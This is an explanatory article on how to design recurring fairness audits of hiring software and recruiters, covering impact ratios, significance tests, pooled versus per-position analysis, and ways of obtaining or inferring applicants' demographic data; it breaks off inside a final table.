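# Periodic and longitudinal fairness audits of deployed hiring systems

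## What is a fairness audit of a hiring system, and why repeat it?

A fairness audit of a hiring system measures how different groups of applicants fare under the software and the people who search for, score, rank, shortlist or reject them. The auditor counts how many members of each group enter a stage of recruitment and how many get through it, compares the pass rates, and checks whether chance alone could explain the gap. Some auditors also inspect the software's code, training data or documentation. A recurring audit repeats the same measurements because a system that passed women and men at equal rates last year may not do so this year, even if nobody has deliberately changed it.

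*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the term "audit" to the social sciences, where an audit study is a field experiment. Starting in the 1970s, researchers and community groups sent real people to look for housing and compared how they were treated. Later researchers sent employers invented résumés that differed in some signal of race or sex, usually the name. Software audits are more varied. Many use only the records of real applicants, and a gap in those records does not by itself show what caused it. The experiments have a different weakness, because most don't follow applicants as far as a job offer. Quillian and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring, and only 13 did so. The analysis still found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

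### From advertisement to offer

Suppose a bookkeeper is looking for work. An employer's staff write a job description, perhaps with help from a language model, and post it on a job platform. The platform's software selects which job seekers see the advertisement, so she may never learn that the job exists. If she does apply, a program extracts her skills and work history from her CV. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 survey by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, lists what may come next: a questionnaire that filters out people without a required licence, a chatbot with basic screening questions, a computer game that yields a competency score, or a recorded video interview from which a model infers personality traits. On other platforms, the recruiter enters filters and keywords, and the software returns a ranked list of matching profiles.

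People do more of the work from here. A recruiter reads the profiles that the software put forward and draws up a shortlist. Managers or personnel staff interview the people on it and choose one, though the employer may use software again at the offer stage to estimate what salary she would accept. Fabris and colleagues point out that employers' records of which hires stayed and which left often serve as training targets for the screening models, so this year's decisions help determine next year's scores.

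In a real pipeline, it can be harder to separate the software's role from people's. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which searches for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. The audit divides the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to a single analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The platform runs the search and returns a list of profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires. Software acts only in the middle stages, but its filters include sex and age, and neither the agency nor the auditor could find out how it matches and ranks people. The human stages were also hard to inspect because the agency kept no record of the analysts' keywords or their reasons for rejecting candidates,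 and employers did not systematically report whom they hired.

Small disparities at separate stages multiply. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, they pass all three at about 73% of the men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An auditor who checked only one stage would see only a 10% gap.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage. If 70 of 500 female applicants reach the shortlist, the women's selection rate is 14%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 100 of 500 male applicants reach the same shortlist, the men's rate is 20%, and the women's impact ratio is 14/20, or 0.70.

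American auditors usually compare this number with 0.80, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Adverse impact means a disparity that calls for justification because it is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

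The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. For that, auditors use a significance test, most simply the two-proportion z-test. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of both groups together. Then

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same prospects. In the example, 170 of 1,000 applicants passed, so p is 0.17 and the denominator is √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.024. Dividing the gap of 0.06 by this gives a z of about 2.5. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce one that far from zero less than 5% of the time. The table compares this case with a smaller employer that has the same rates and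 a much larger one with a narrower gap.

| Applicants in each group | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | z | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 (20%) | 70 (14%) | 0.70 | 2.53 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 10 (20%) | 7 (14%) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 1,800 (18%) | 0.90 | 3.60 | 0.0003 |

The employer with 50 applicants in each group has the same ratio as the first, but the ratio means very little with groups this small. If one more woman had passed, it would have been 0.80 and the employer would have met the four-fifths rule. The employer may still have a real disparity, because a test on so few people would miss many of them. The largest employer meets the rule comfortably, yet chance alone would very rarely produce a gap like the one it has. Galdón-Clavell therefore reports the ratio, the test result and the group sizes together.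 She uses the chi-square test, whose statistic for two groups is the square of the z statistic, and switches to Fisher's exact test when the numbers are small.

A ratio below 0.80 does not by itself establish illegality. Under Title VII, the US employment discrimination statute, a claim based on such a disparity has three steps. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing must identify an equally effective practice that would do less harm. An audit mostly provides evidence for the first step, and a single ratio for the whole pipeline is weak evidence because it does not identify the practice. European Union law has the related concept of indirect discrimination but, as Galdón-Clavell notes, no numerical threshold.

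The rule's official standing in the United States is now uncertain. The Justice Department argues in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate effect on some group, so an employer who risks liability for outcomes alone will start to make decisions by race in order to even them out. But the Supreme Court reasoned in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that requirements with no real bearing on the job, in that case a high-school education and an intelligence test, can shut people out whatever the employer intended. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its version of the Guidelines in November 2026, with effect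 from January 2027. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Rescission would not change the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue over adverse impact. The 0.80 line will probably survive as a benchmark either way, because auditors already use it in places where it never had legal force, such as Barcelona.

### Four kinds of audit, and who performs them

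A snapshot audit pools one period's data into a single result, such as one impact ratio for everyone who applied in 2025. A periodic audit is a snapshot audit repeated at set intervals. New York City requires one every year for automated hiring tools. A longitudinal audit tracks the same measures over time and, where possible, the same people or positions. Continuous monitoring means computing the measures as decisions are made, with a rule for when to raise an alarm.

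A series of periodic audits is not automatically a longitudinal audit, because each may measure a different outcome. If the first auditor counts applicants who cleared a score and the next counts applicants whom a recruiter invited to interview, the difference between their ratios has no clear meaning. Galdón-Clavell argues that deployers, the employers and agencies that use the software, should supplement periodic audits with continuous monitoring, because a yearly figure documents a problem only after the fact. She is affiliated with Eticas, an auditing organisation, so she has an interest in the matter, but her point about delay holds regardless.

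What an audit can cover depends largely on who performs it. The vendor has the code and may have data from many clients, but it may never learn what recruiters did with its rankings. The deployer can see what recruiters did but may not have access to the code, as in Barcelona. Either can also withhold unfavorable findings. Amazon discovered that its own résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only years later, when Reuters reported it.

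Outside auditors vary just as much. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the American policy institute Brookings, compares two early cases. The interview company HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which read the documentation of one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse the company's data or test its models. Researchers from Northeastern University examined data and source code behind seven models at pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests. Each company paid its auditors, though the researchers had other financial support and were paid through a grant before they delivered results. Regulators have a more indirect role. Under the Guidelines, federal enforcement agencies can in some circumstances ask an employer to evaluate the separate components of its selection process.

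Few of these arrangements cover both the software and the people. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), an interview study centred on a recruitment agency with mostly Danish participants, describes a plan to help the agency run periodic audits of both its recommendation software and its recruiters' manual matching, using the same set of fairness measures.

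### What moves between two audits

At Barcelona Activa, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining of a model and no deliberate intervention. According to Galdón-Clavell, such a gap can change without anyone planning it when different people apply, analysts change how they work, the vendor updates the platform, or the labour market shifts.

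Software updates are the most obvious reason a hiring system's fairness may change between audits. A vendor may release a new version to improve search results without considering fairness, and a deployer that cannot inspect the matching logic may not notice that it has changed. Retraining on last year's hires has a similar effect through the feedback loop that Fabris and colleagues describe. Recruiters' habits also change. A new analyst may prefer different keywords, or a busy one may stop reading after the first page of results, and later auditors cannot recover these choices if nobody records them.

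Score cut-offs deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because changing the cut-off can change the impact ratio even when the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If half the men clear the cut-off, about 42% of the women will too, for a ratio of 0.84. If the cut-off rises until only a tenth of the men clear it, about 6.9% of the women will, for a ratio of 0.69. The effective cut-off can rise without the employer deciding to raise it, as when a weak labour market brings more applications for the same number of interview slots.

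The mix of vacancies can mislead an auditor even more. Suppose an employer passes half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of all applicants for engineering jobs, and men and women pass at the same rate for each job. If more of the men apply to the warehouse in the second year and more of the women apply to engineering, the overall pass rate rises for men and falls for women, even though the rates for each job haven't changed.

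| | Men: applied / passed | Women: applied / passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, warehouse | 500 / 250 | 500 / 250 | 1.00 |
| Year 1, engineering | 500 / 50 | 500 / 50 | 1.00 |
| Year 1, both jobs | 1,000 / 300 | 1,000 / 300 | 1.00 |
| Year 2, warehouse | 700 / 350 | 300 / 150 | 1.00 |
| Year 2, engineering | 300 / 30 | 700 / 70 | 1.00 |
| Year 2, both jobs | 1,000 / 380 | 1,000 / 220 | 0.58 |

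Within each job, the system treats women and men exactly as it did in the first year. But a snapshot audit of the second year would report severe adverse impact, and anyone who compared the two years would conclude that the system had gone wrong.

To separate a change in the system from a change in who applies, an auditor has to hold one of them constant. Computing the ratio for each job separately, known as position-level analysis, immediately shows why the table is misleading. Another method is to apply the second year's pass rates to the first year's mix of applicants, which here gives 30% for both sexes and a ratio of 1.00. Recruiters' judgments are much harder to replay, but an auditor can check the software more directly by running last year's stored applications through this year's version. Any change in the scores must then come from the software. This check requires the stored applications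 and either the old version or its original scores. Brookings recommends that companies keep deployed models and the relevant data for future audits.

An auditor using any of these methods still has to examine how the applicant pool was formed. Lambrecht and Tucker, whose 2019 study Galdón-Clavell cites, found that advertisements for science and technology careers reached fewer women than men, although the advertiser had targeted both alike. If the women in the table applied to engineering because a platform showed them few warehouse jobs, then the hiring system itself produced the shift in who applied, and an auditor who adjusted for that shift would have removed the disparity that needed explaining.

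## How is a recurring audit designed?

An auditor first decides at which points in the hiring process to count people, for example whether to start with everyone who saw the advertisement or only those who applied. Later auditors have to count at the same points.

### Stages, software and people

A single search for candidates can contain several of these points. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. A Jobindex recruiter who takes on a vacancy first sees 100 CVs recommended by a model, and can then search a database of more than 180,000. Kaya and Bogers measured the balance of women and men in five sets: all 100 recommendations, the top of that list, the CVs the recruiter saw on screen, the CVs she opened, and the people she contacted. They cut the top of the list at the number of people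 the recruiter contacted, so if she wrote to 18 people, they took the model's first 18. Jobindex would have used that list if nobody had checked the software. Their count stops at contact because Jobindex does not find out whom its clients hire.

New York City requires an audit of the software only, which gives the vendor a result it can act on but can miss disparities that recruiters introduce. Suppose the software recommends half of the men and half of the women, and recruiters advance all of them, plus one in five of the rejected men and one in twenty of the rejected women. The software's impact ratio is 1.00, but the combined selection rates are 60% for men and 52.5% for women, a ratio of 0.88. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, proposes checking whether the software defers to people, and whether people override it, at comparable rates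 for each group.

Counts alone can't show whether the software or the recruiters caused a gap. Jobindex recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seemed to fill. A difference between assisted and unassisted searches may therefore come from differences between the vacancies. An employer could rule this out by randomly choosing which vacancies come with recommendations.

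An audit that covers the whole hiring pipeline can still miss disparities if it compares only overall figures. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. This comparison spans the pipeline from registration to hiring, although Galdón-Clavell presents it as the clean result that an audit of the model alone would have produced. She found the disparities by breaking the figures down by stage and by kind of job.

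### Pooled and position-level figures

Pooling jobs can create a disparity that exists in no single job, as in the warehouse and engineering example. It can also hide disparities that exist within individual jobs. Suppose an employer hires drivers and call-centre staff, and 400 men and 400 women apply for each job.

| | Men: applied / passed | Women: applied / passed | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
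|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 400 / 200 (50%) | 400 / 120 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Call centre | 400 / 120 (30%) | 400 / 200 (50%) | 1.67 |
| Both jobs | 800 / 320 (40%) | 800 / 320 (40%) | 1.00 |

Women face severe adverse impact in the driving job and men face it in the call centre, but an auditor who pooled the two jobs would report perfect equality. Within each job, the gap is nearly six times the size that chance would typically produce.

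*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found no adverse impact when it pooled pymetrics' recommendations across positions, but when it analyzed each position separately, it found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of them. The researchers' summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, explains this with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In the study's data, however, positions with adverse impact against white applicants were only about a twentieth as common as those with adverse impact against Black applicants, so pooling probably diluted disparities more often than it cancelled them.

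Analyzing each position separately means working with small samples. If 30 men and 30 women apply and 15 of the men pass, the z-test becomes significant only when seven or fewer women pass, which is an impact ratio of 0.47 or lower. Bommasani and colleagues included a position only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and they had results for Black applicants at 772 of 1,746 positions. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false positives, so they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which tightens the significance threshold so that, on average, no more than 5% of the flagged positions are false positives.

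Merging similar jobs, even into broad occupational groups, hid nearly all of the adverse impact in the pymetrics data. It seems better to use a longer window for positions with few applicants, state how many positions and applicants the analysis left out, and publish the pooled figure beside the others.

### Groups and intersections

New York City's law covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. An audit limited to these can miss disparities that depend on other traits, such as age. In Barcelona, women's shortlisting rate was 94% of men's among candidates aged 16 to 25 but 77% among those aged 46 to 55. However, each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 combinations, and adding five age bands makes 70, many with only a few people.

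Auditors in New York may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) would require the company to justify the exclusion and still report the group's size and selection rate. A later auditor could then combine the group's results from several years.

An impact ratio cannot reveal a group that is missing from the data. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's active labour force, but the agency's records contained none. Galdón-Clavell noticed this only because she compared the records with the official labour-force survey, and she could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach these people or someone had removed their records while cleaning the data. Impact ratios also work poorly for disability. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an assessment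 that predicts performance on average but screens out a disabled person for reasons unrelated to the job. To find such cases, an auditor needs to know who asked for an adjustment and how the employer responded.

The impact ratio can mislead anyone following it over time, because it compares each group with the most selected group, which may change. Suppose 20% of white, 18% of Asian and 15% of Black applicants pass in the first year, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. If the Asian rate rises to 25% in the second year and nothing else changes, the ratio for Black applicants drops to 0.60. The auditor can avoid confusion by publishing every group's selection rate and adding a second ratio with a fixed comparison group.

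### How 40 interviews led to a measure

Kaya and Bogers chose their measure after interviewing people it would affect. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* describes their 40 interviews with 10 recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, 9 job seekers and representatives of 5 companies. Kaya and Bogers first asked what fairness in hiring meant. They then described a search for a well-paid IT manager in which all the top results were men, and later asked how to judge a list of 20 recommended candidates.

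Most interviewees first defined fairness in terms of individuals, saying that anyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their age or sex. When they had a list of candidates to judge, they started to compare groups. One recruiter thought that 18 women on a list of 20 would be a problem if the pool of candidates was evenly split. A job seeker thought that a list of nurses should contain more women than men because most nurses are women. Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas.

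Kaya and Bogers then matched these answers to measures in the research literature. The comparison with the pool corresponds to conditional demographic parity, which holds when women and men in a given comparison population have the same chance of selection. Recruiters also admitted that their attention fades, in one case at around the twentieth CV. To account for this, a measure called skew compares a group's share of the top results with its share of the pool. Kaya and Bogers matched other answers to the diversity of the list and to coverage, the share of job seekers whom the system ever puts forward.

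Interviews like these can identify measures that people understand and accept, but this sample was narrow. Seven of the nine job seekers were men, and most companies Jobindex approached declined to take part. One of the two researchers also works for Jobindex.

Some tools score candidates without recommending any. For these tools, New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This is easy to compute, but the median may be far from the employer's actual cutoff. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates needs to compare the share of each group that scores in the top tenth.

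### Comparison populations and conditional measures

The ratio that Kaya and Bogers settled on is

$$\frac{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{woman},\, Q)}{P(\text{selected} \mid \text{man},\, Q)}$$

where Q is the comparison population. Most of what the ratio means depends on Q. The interviewees wanted it to contain the candidates qualified for the job. For their main results, Kaya and Bogers instead used every CV that was online in a given month. A ratio below 1 could then mean that recruiters overlooked women, or simply that many of the month's vacancies were for electricians. When they counted only the CVs in one job category at a time, the ratios for the categories most dominated by one sex ran from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care.

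Using applicants as the comparison group tests how the employer selects. Using the local labour force also tests how well the employer reaches people, but the result depends partly on where people choose to apply. The data on either group must be up to date. Galdón-Clavell compared records from 2017 to 2022 with survey figures from 2019 to 2021, which can reveal a missing age group but cannot track small changes from year to year.

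Conditional measures compare people within the same category. In Barcelona, women's shortlisting rate was 101% of men's for low-paid vacancies and 79% for those in the middle salary band. The ratio was 103% for part-time jobs and 76% for full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell preferred separate ratios to a regression that would adjust for several factors at once, partly because staff can understand and act on the ratios. The agency's data also lacked qualifications and work experience, which a regression would most need.

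The salary band a person is matched to may itself result from bias. The same agency matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries averaging €1,147 less than men's, and women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. If the agency steered women towards lower pay, a comparison within salary bands would not detect it.

Comparing applicants only within the same grade can hide a disparity caused by past promotions. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally able women apply, and their previous managers had promoted half of the men but only a quarter of the women to senior posts. The hiring system passes 40% of senior applicants and 10% of the rest, whatever their sex. Overall, 25% of the men and 17.5% of the women pass, a ratio of 0.70, but the ratio within each grade is 1.00. Whether the employer can defend the overall difference depends on whether the job requires senior experience. An auditor should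 therefore condition only on factors that the job requires and that the hiring system did not assign, and should always report the unconditional ratio as well.

Auditing one decision at a time has the same problem. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, presents a program that scores each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race and similar traits set to those of the advantaged group, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. In a test on census data, reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that the program ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed. This result is less impressive because Barach defined harm by the same substitution. The tests used census incomes and criminal risk scores, not hiring records. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because traits that Barach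 classed as merit, such as education, also correlated with sex and race.

### Windows, and what to hold fixed

Kaya and Bogers divided 27 months of records into monthly windows. Shorter windows date a change more precisely but contain fewer people. Suppose men pass at 20% and women at 16%, an impact ratio of 0.80. An auditor needs about 1,450 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap, so an employer with 500 of each a month would need to combine three months of data. Testing every month also creates a new chance of a false alarm each time, so auditors need statistical tests designed for repeated checks.

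The dates an audit covers can also distort its results. Jobindex recruiters spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, so comparing a month with the same month a year earlier is safer. An audit period that spans a software update mixes results from two versions of the system. Auditors also need to group applicants by application date and wait until the employer has decided on all of them, or those still waiting for a decision will be counted as rejections.

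Auditors also choose whether to count people or applications. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applies for five jobs in that time contributes five closely related results if applications are counted. The z-test assumes that results are independent, so it will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The auditor should keep the same definitions from round to round: the boundaries of each stage, the outcome that counts as success, the groups, the minimum sample and the treatment of people who do not state their sex or race. A change in software settings can undermine these definitions unnoticed. For example, some pymetrics clients see two categories of applicant, while others see three or five. If a client switches from two categories to five, the auditor has to decide again which ones count as a pass. When a definition has to change, the auditor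 can compute one round under both the old and new definitions to see how much of the apparent trend comes from the change.

### The records a repeatable audit needs

These methods work only if someone kept the right data when each decision was made.

| Record for each decision | What a later auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Stable pseudonymous applicant ID | Follow one person through stages, vacancies and years without a name |
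| Vacancy, with its sector, salary and hours | Compute position-level and conditional ratios |
| Dates of application and decision | Assign people to windows and match changes to updates |
| Model version | Separate a change in the software from a change in who applied |
| Score | Recompute the ratio at a different cut-off |
| Cut-off and other settings | Check whether a stricter setting explains a wider gap |
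| Recruiter's search terms and filters | Reconstruct whom the recruiter could have found |
| Outcome at each stage, including for people passed over | Locate the stage where a gap opens |

Few organisations keep all of this. The pymetrics dataset has the applicant ID, position, employer, date, model and score, but not the employers' final decisions. Jobindex logs its recruiters' searches and each CV they view, open or act on, but not the final hires. Barcelona Activa has stage outcomes, but not the search terms or any record of the people the platform left out of its results. Without that record, an auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for the search.

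Even a company that keeps its old models may be unable to rerun them for every past applicant. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 past applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run them through 495 of its models. The company had changed its infrastructure over the years and could produce results for only 939 of the applicants.

### What equal selection rates leave out

A lottery would pass every test described so far because it would select all groups at equal rates, apart from chance, but it would not help the employer find people who can do the job. A tool with unequal selection rates may still measure something the job requires, and the Uniform Guidelines set out how an American employer can show this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's planned rescission would also remove its version of that framework, although the Commission has said other agencies could keep applying theirs,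 according to the National Law Review.

Pymetrics trained each of its models to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. A model trained this way favours applicants who resemble existing staff, and this resemblance may have little to do with performance. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent data on applicants' ability, so they could not tell whether the recommendations were accurate.

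Employers have performance records only for the people they hired, so if the software rejects capable women, those records won't reveal the mistake. In the human-resources magazine HCAMag (*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*), Sarah Bana, a co-author of the pymetrics study, recommends that employers periodically advance a small random sample of the applicants the software would have rejected and track how they do. If these applicants perform as well as the others, the software is rejecting people for no good reason.

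To make the comparison fair, the employer would have to hide from interviewers and managers which applicants came in through the draw. It would also have to link its screening data to its performance data. Bana notes that most organisations keep the two in separate systems.

The experiment requires many interviews but produces little data on job performance. Suppose an employer rejects 5,000 people a year and advances 2% of them, adding 100 interviews. If one in ten gets the job, the employer has ten new performance records, too few to detect anything but a very large difference, let alone to compare women with men. Interview ratings would provide 100 observations much sooner, but they reflect interviewers' opinions, which can be biased, as can managers' later appraisals. Some of the extra hires may fail in the job. If the number of interviews is fixed, each person selected by the draw also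 displaces someone with a higher score. A narrower version samples only people just below the cut-off, which tests whether the cut-off is too strict but gives no information about those far below it. The full version makes most sense for very large employers, or for a vendor that can combine results from many clients.

### Written criteria and a fixed plan

Lam and colleagues adapt a method from financial auditing to make these choices open to inspection. In their "criterion audit," the auditor checks a company against a public list of criteria, each specific enough that evidence can settle whether the company meets it. The auditor first learns what the system does, and the company then submits documents as evidence. The auditor verifies the documents, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation, and publishes a verdict on each criterion and an overall opinion.

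Their list for New York City covers many of the decisions above. The data must span no more than a year. The company must justify its cut-off, disclose every setting clients can change, report the uncertainty of its impact ratios and explain any ratio below 0.80. It must also name someone who is responsible for the risk of bias and has real influence over changes to the product. A different auditor can apply the same list a year later and see which answers have changed.

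In this version the company does the calculations and the auditor only checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors judge a test more impartially when they did not run it, but accept that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. They all work for BABL AI, a company that sells such audits, and they acknowledge that clients can shop around for a lenient auditor. A sensible compromise would be to verify the documents every year and recompute the main ratios from the raw records.

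Criteria still leave the auditor with choices in the analysis. Five decisions with two options each, such as whether to count people or applications and whether to use monthly or quarterly windows, allow 32 versions of the same audit, and anyone who has seen the results can pick the most flattering one. The auditor can prevent this by writing down the full analysis plan before opening the data, giving a dated copy to someone outside the company, and labelling any later additions as exploratory. The plan should also state what happens if a disparity crosses a given threshold. Galdón-Clavell recommends that organisations agree on review and escalation procedures for that case.

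She also argues that regulators should let organisations justify their own methods instead of prescribing one procedure, because the relevant questions differ between settings. This can work for a recurring audit as long as each organisation uses the same method in every round, but it makes figures harder to compare between employers.

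## Where does the demographic data come from, and what if much of it is missing?

An auditor comparing women's and men's selection rates has to know which applicants are women and which are men. She can ask the applicants, use records that an employer or public body already holds, or infer the answer from names, photographs or addresses. Each source leaves gaps or introduces errors, which can change from one audit to the next.

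### Asking applicants

Response rates for demographic questions depend heavily on who asks and when. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes a large employer whose standard application asks about gender, race, disability and veteran status. Fewer than 1% of its applicants' records have no gender data, and fewer than 3% of applicants identify as non-binary or decline to disclose. LinkedIn invites its US members to fill in a separate voluntary survey, and only about 6% have stated their race or ethnicity.

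At pymetrics, about 40% of applicants stated their race, and 52% of records lack gender. Only 0.17% of applicants chose "prefer not to say" for gender, so outright refusal explains very little of the missing data. According to Bommasani and colleagues, each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect demographic data, and some employers may already have asked their applicants. Many of the blanks are therefore probably from people pymetrics never asked. An auditor should count these blanks separately from refusals, because an employer can let pymetrics ask for the data by changing a setting.

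People who refuse to give demographic data are unlikely to be typical. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) surveyed 796 people in the AI community, of whom 32 withheld their gender and 65 their race. Refusals clustered, with 24 of the 32 also withholding their sexual orientation. For each of gender, race, sexual orientation and disability status, people who withheld the information had lower overall scores than any group that disclosed it. The respondents were not job applicants, but fear of discrimination is a plausible reason for withholding data in both settings. If so, an audit is most likely to miss the people with the most discrimination to report.

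LinkedIn's survey skews differently, toward senior members. About 35% of white and 33% of Black respondents held senior roles. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), Osoba, He and colleagues, who work or worked at LinkedIn, estimate the shares in a random sample of US members at 23% and 22%. They also tried to correct for who responds by giving more weight to respondents who resembled non-respondents. The corrected figures showed the right direction of bias, but not reliably its size.

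### Using existing records

Employers often hold demographic data that their vendors lack, so joining the two sets of records can fill many gaps. Public bodies also have incomplete records. At Barcelona Activa, 24.0% of records lack gender and 14.5% lack country of origin. Even when recorded, country of origin is a poor substitute for ethnicity because it doesn't identify the children of immigrants.

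Official statistics cover nearly everyone, but usually only in aggregate. A census table gives the number of Black residents in a ZIP code without identifying them. To link state records to individual applicants, an auditor would need a shared identifier and legal permission to process sensitive data.

Categories also change. LinkedIn uses six racial and ethnic categories based on the US government's 1997 standard. A 2024 revision of that standard adds "Middle Eastern or North African", and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Once employers adopt it too, some applicants whom one audit counted as white will be in the new category in the next audit. The European Union has no common scheme. Osoba and colleagues point out that migration status, religion, Roma descent and African descent matter to different degrees in different member states.

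### Inferring gender from a first name

For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2026) inferred the gender of about 26,000 candidates without access to LinkedIn's own data. They looked up each first name in US Social Security Administration records and assigned the more common gender for that name. If the name was missing, they tried two commercial services, GenderAPI and Genderize.io. This left 2.3% of candidates without a label.

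Two of the researchers checked the labels by classifying 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and any photographs, and agreed with the automatic labels 95% of the time. Nobody asked the candidates themselves, so this figure only measures agreement with two observers. An observer's impression may be the right measure for studying how recruiters react to a profile, since recruiters see the same name and photograph. It is less suitable for studying how people of a given gender fare. The method also had no category for non-binary people.

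Mislabelling the gender of 5% of applicants changes the measured impact ratio little when the groups are similar in size, but it can change it much more when one group is small. Suppose 20% of men and 14% of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.70. With equal numbers of men and women and 5% of each mislabelled at random, the measured ratio is 0.73. If 900 men and 100 women apply instead, the auditor labels 45 men as women and 5 women as men, so almost a third of the apparent women are men. The measured ratio rises to about 0.80, which hides about a third of the shortfall from parity. The measured ratio can also rise over time with no change in the hiring system, if women become a smaller share of applicants.

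### Inferring race from a surname and an address

For race, American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, derive the formula, where r is race, s is surname and g is ZIP code:

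$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. The applicant's ZIP code is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans, 8 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 100,000 others. Multiplying each group's surname share by its ZIP code figure gives 0.6 for white, 2.4 for Black and 0.2 for other, a total of 3.2. Dividing each product by the total gives a 19% probability that the applicant is white, 75% that they are Black and 6% that they belong to another group.

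The BISG formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group, which is often false. Koreatown in Los Angeles, for example, has more people called Kim than you would expect from its number of Asian Americans. Earlier research also found BISG less accurate for younger people, possibly because its tables come from the 2010 census. This is a problem for hiring audits, and the tables get older with each round.

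LinkedIn has not published a misclassification rate because it keeps each member's probabilities of belonging to different groups and never assigns anyone to one group. It compared these probabilities with members' survey answers. Adding first names barely helped, and dropping the address slightly improved the overall fit but made estimates worse for smaller groups. The comparison covers only the 6% who answered the survey.

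An auditor can label each person with their most likely group, or use the probabilities as weights, so that the applicant above counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and about a fifth of a white one. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly labels can mislead, using the example of a lender that can infer race only from addresses. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The first two rows of the table are the paper's examples; the weighted figures and the last row apply the same arithmetic.

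| Lender's approval rates | True gap (points) | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood 100%, poor neighbourhood 0%, whatever the group | 40 | 100 | 40 |
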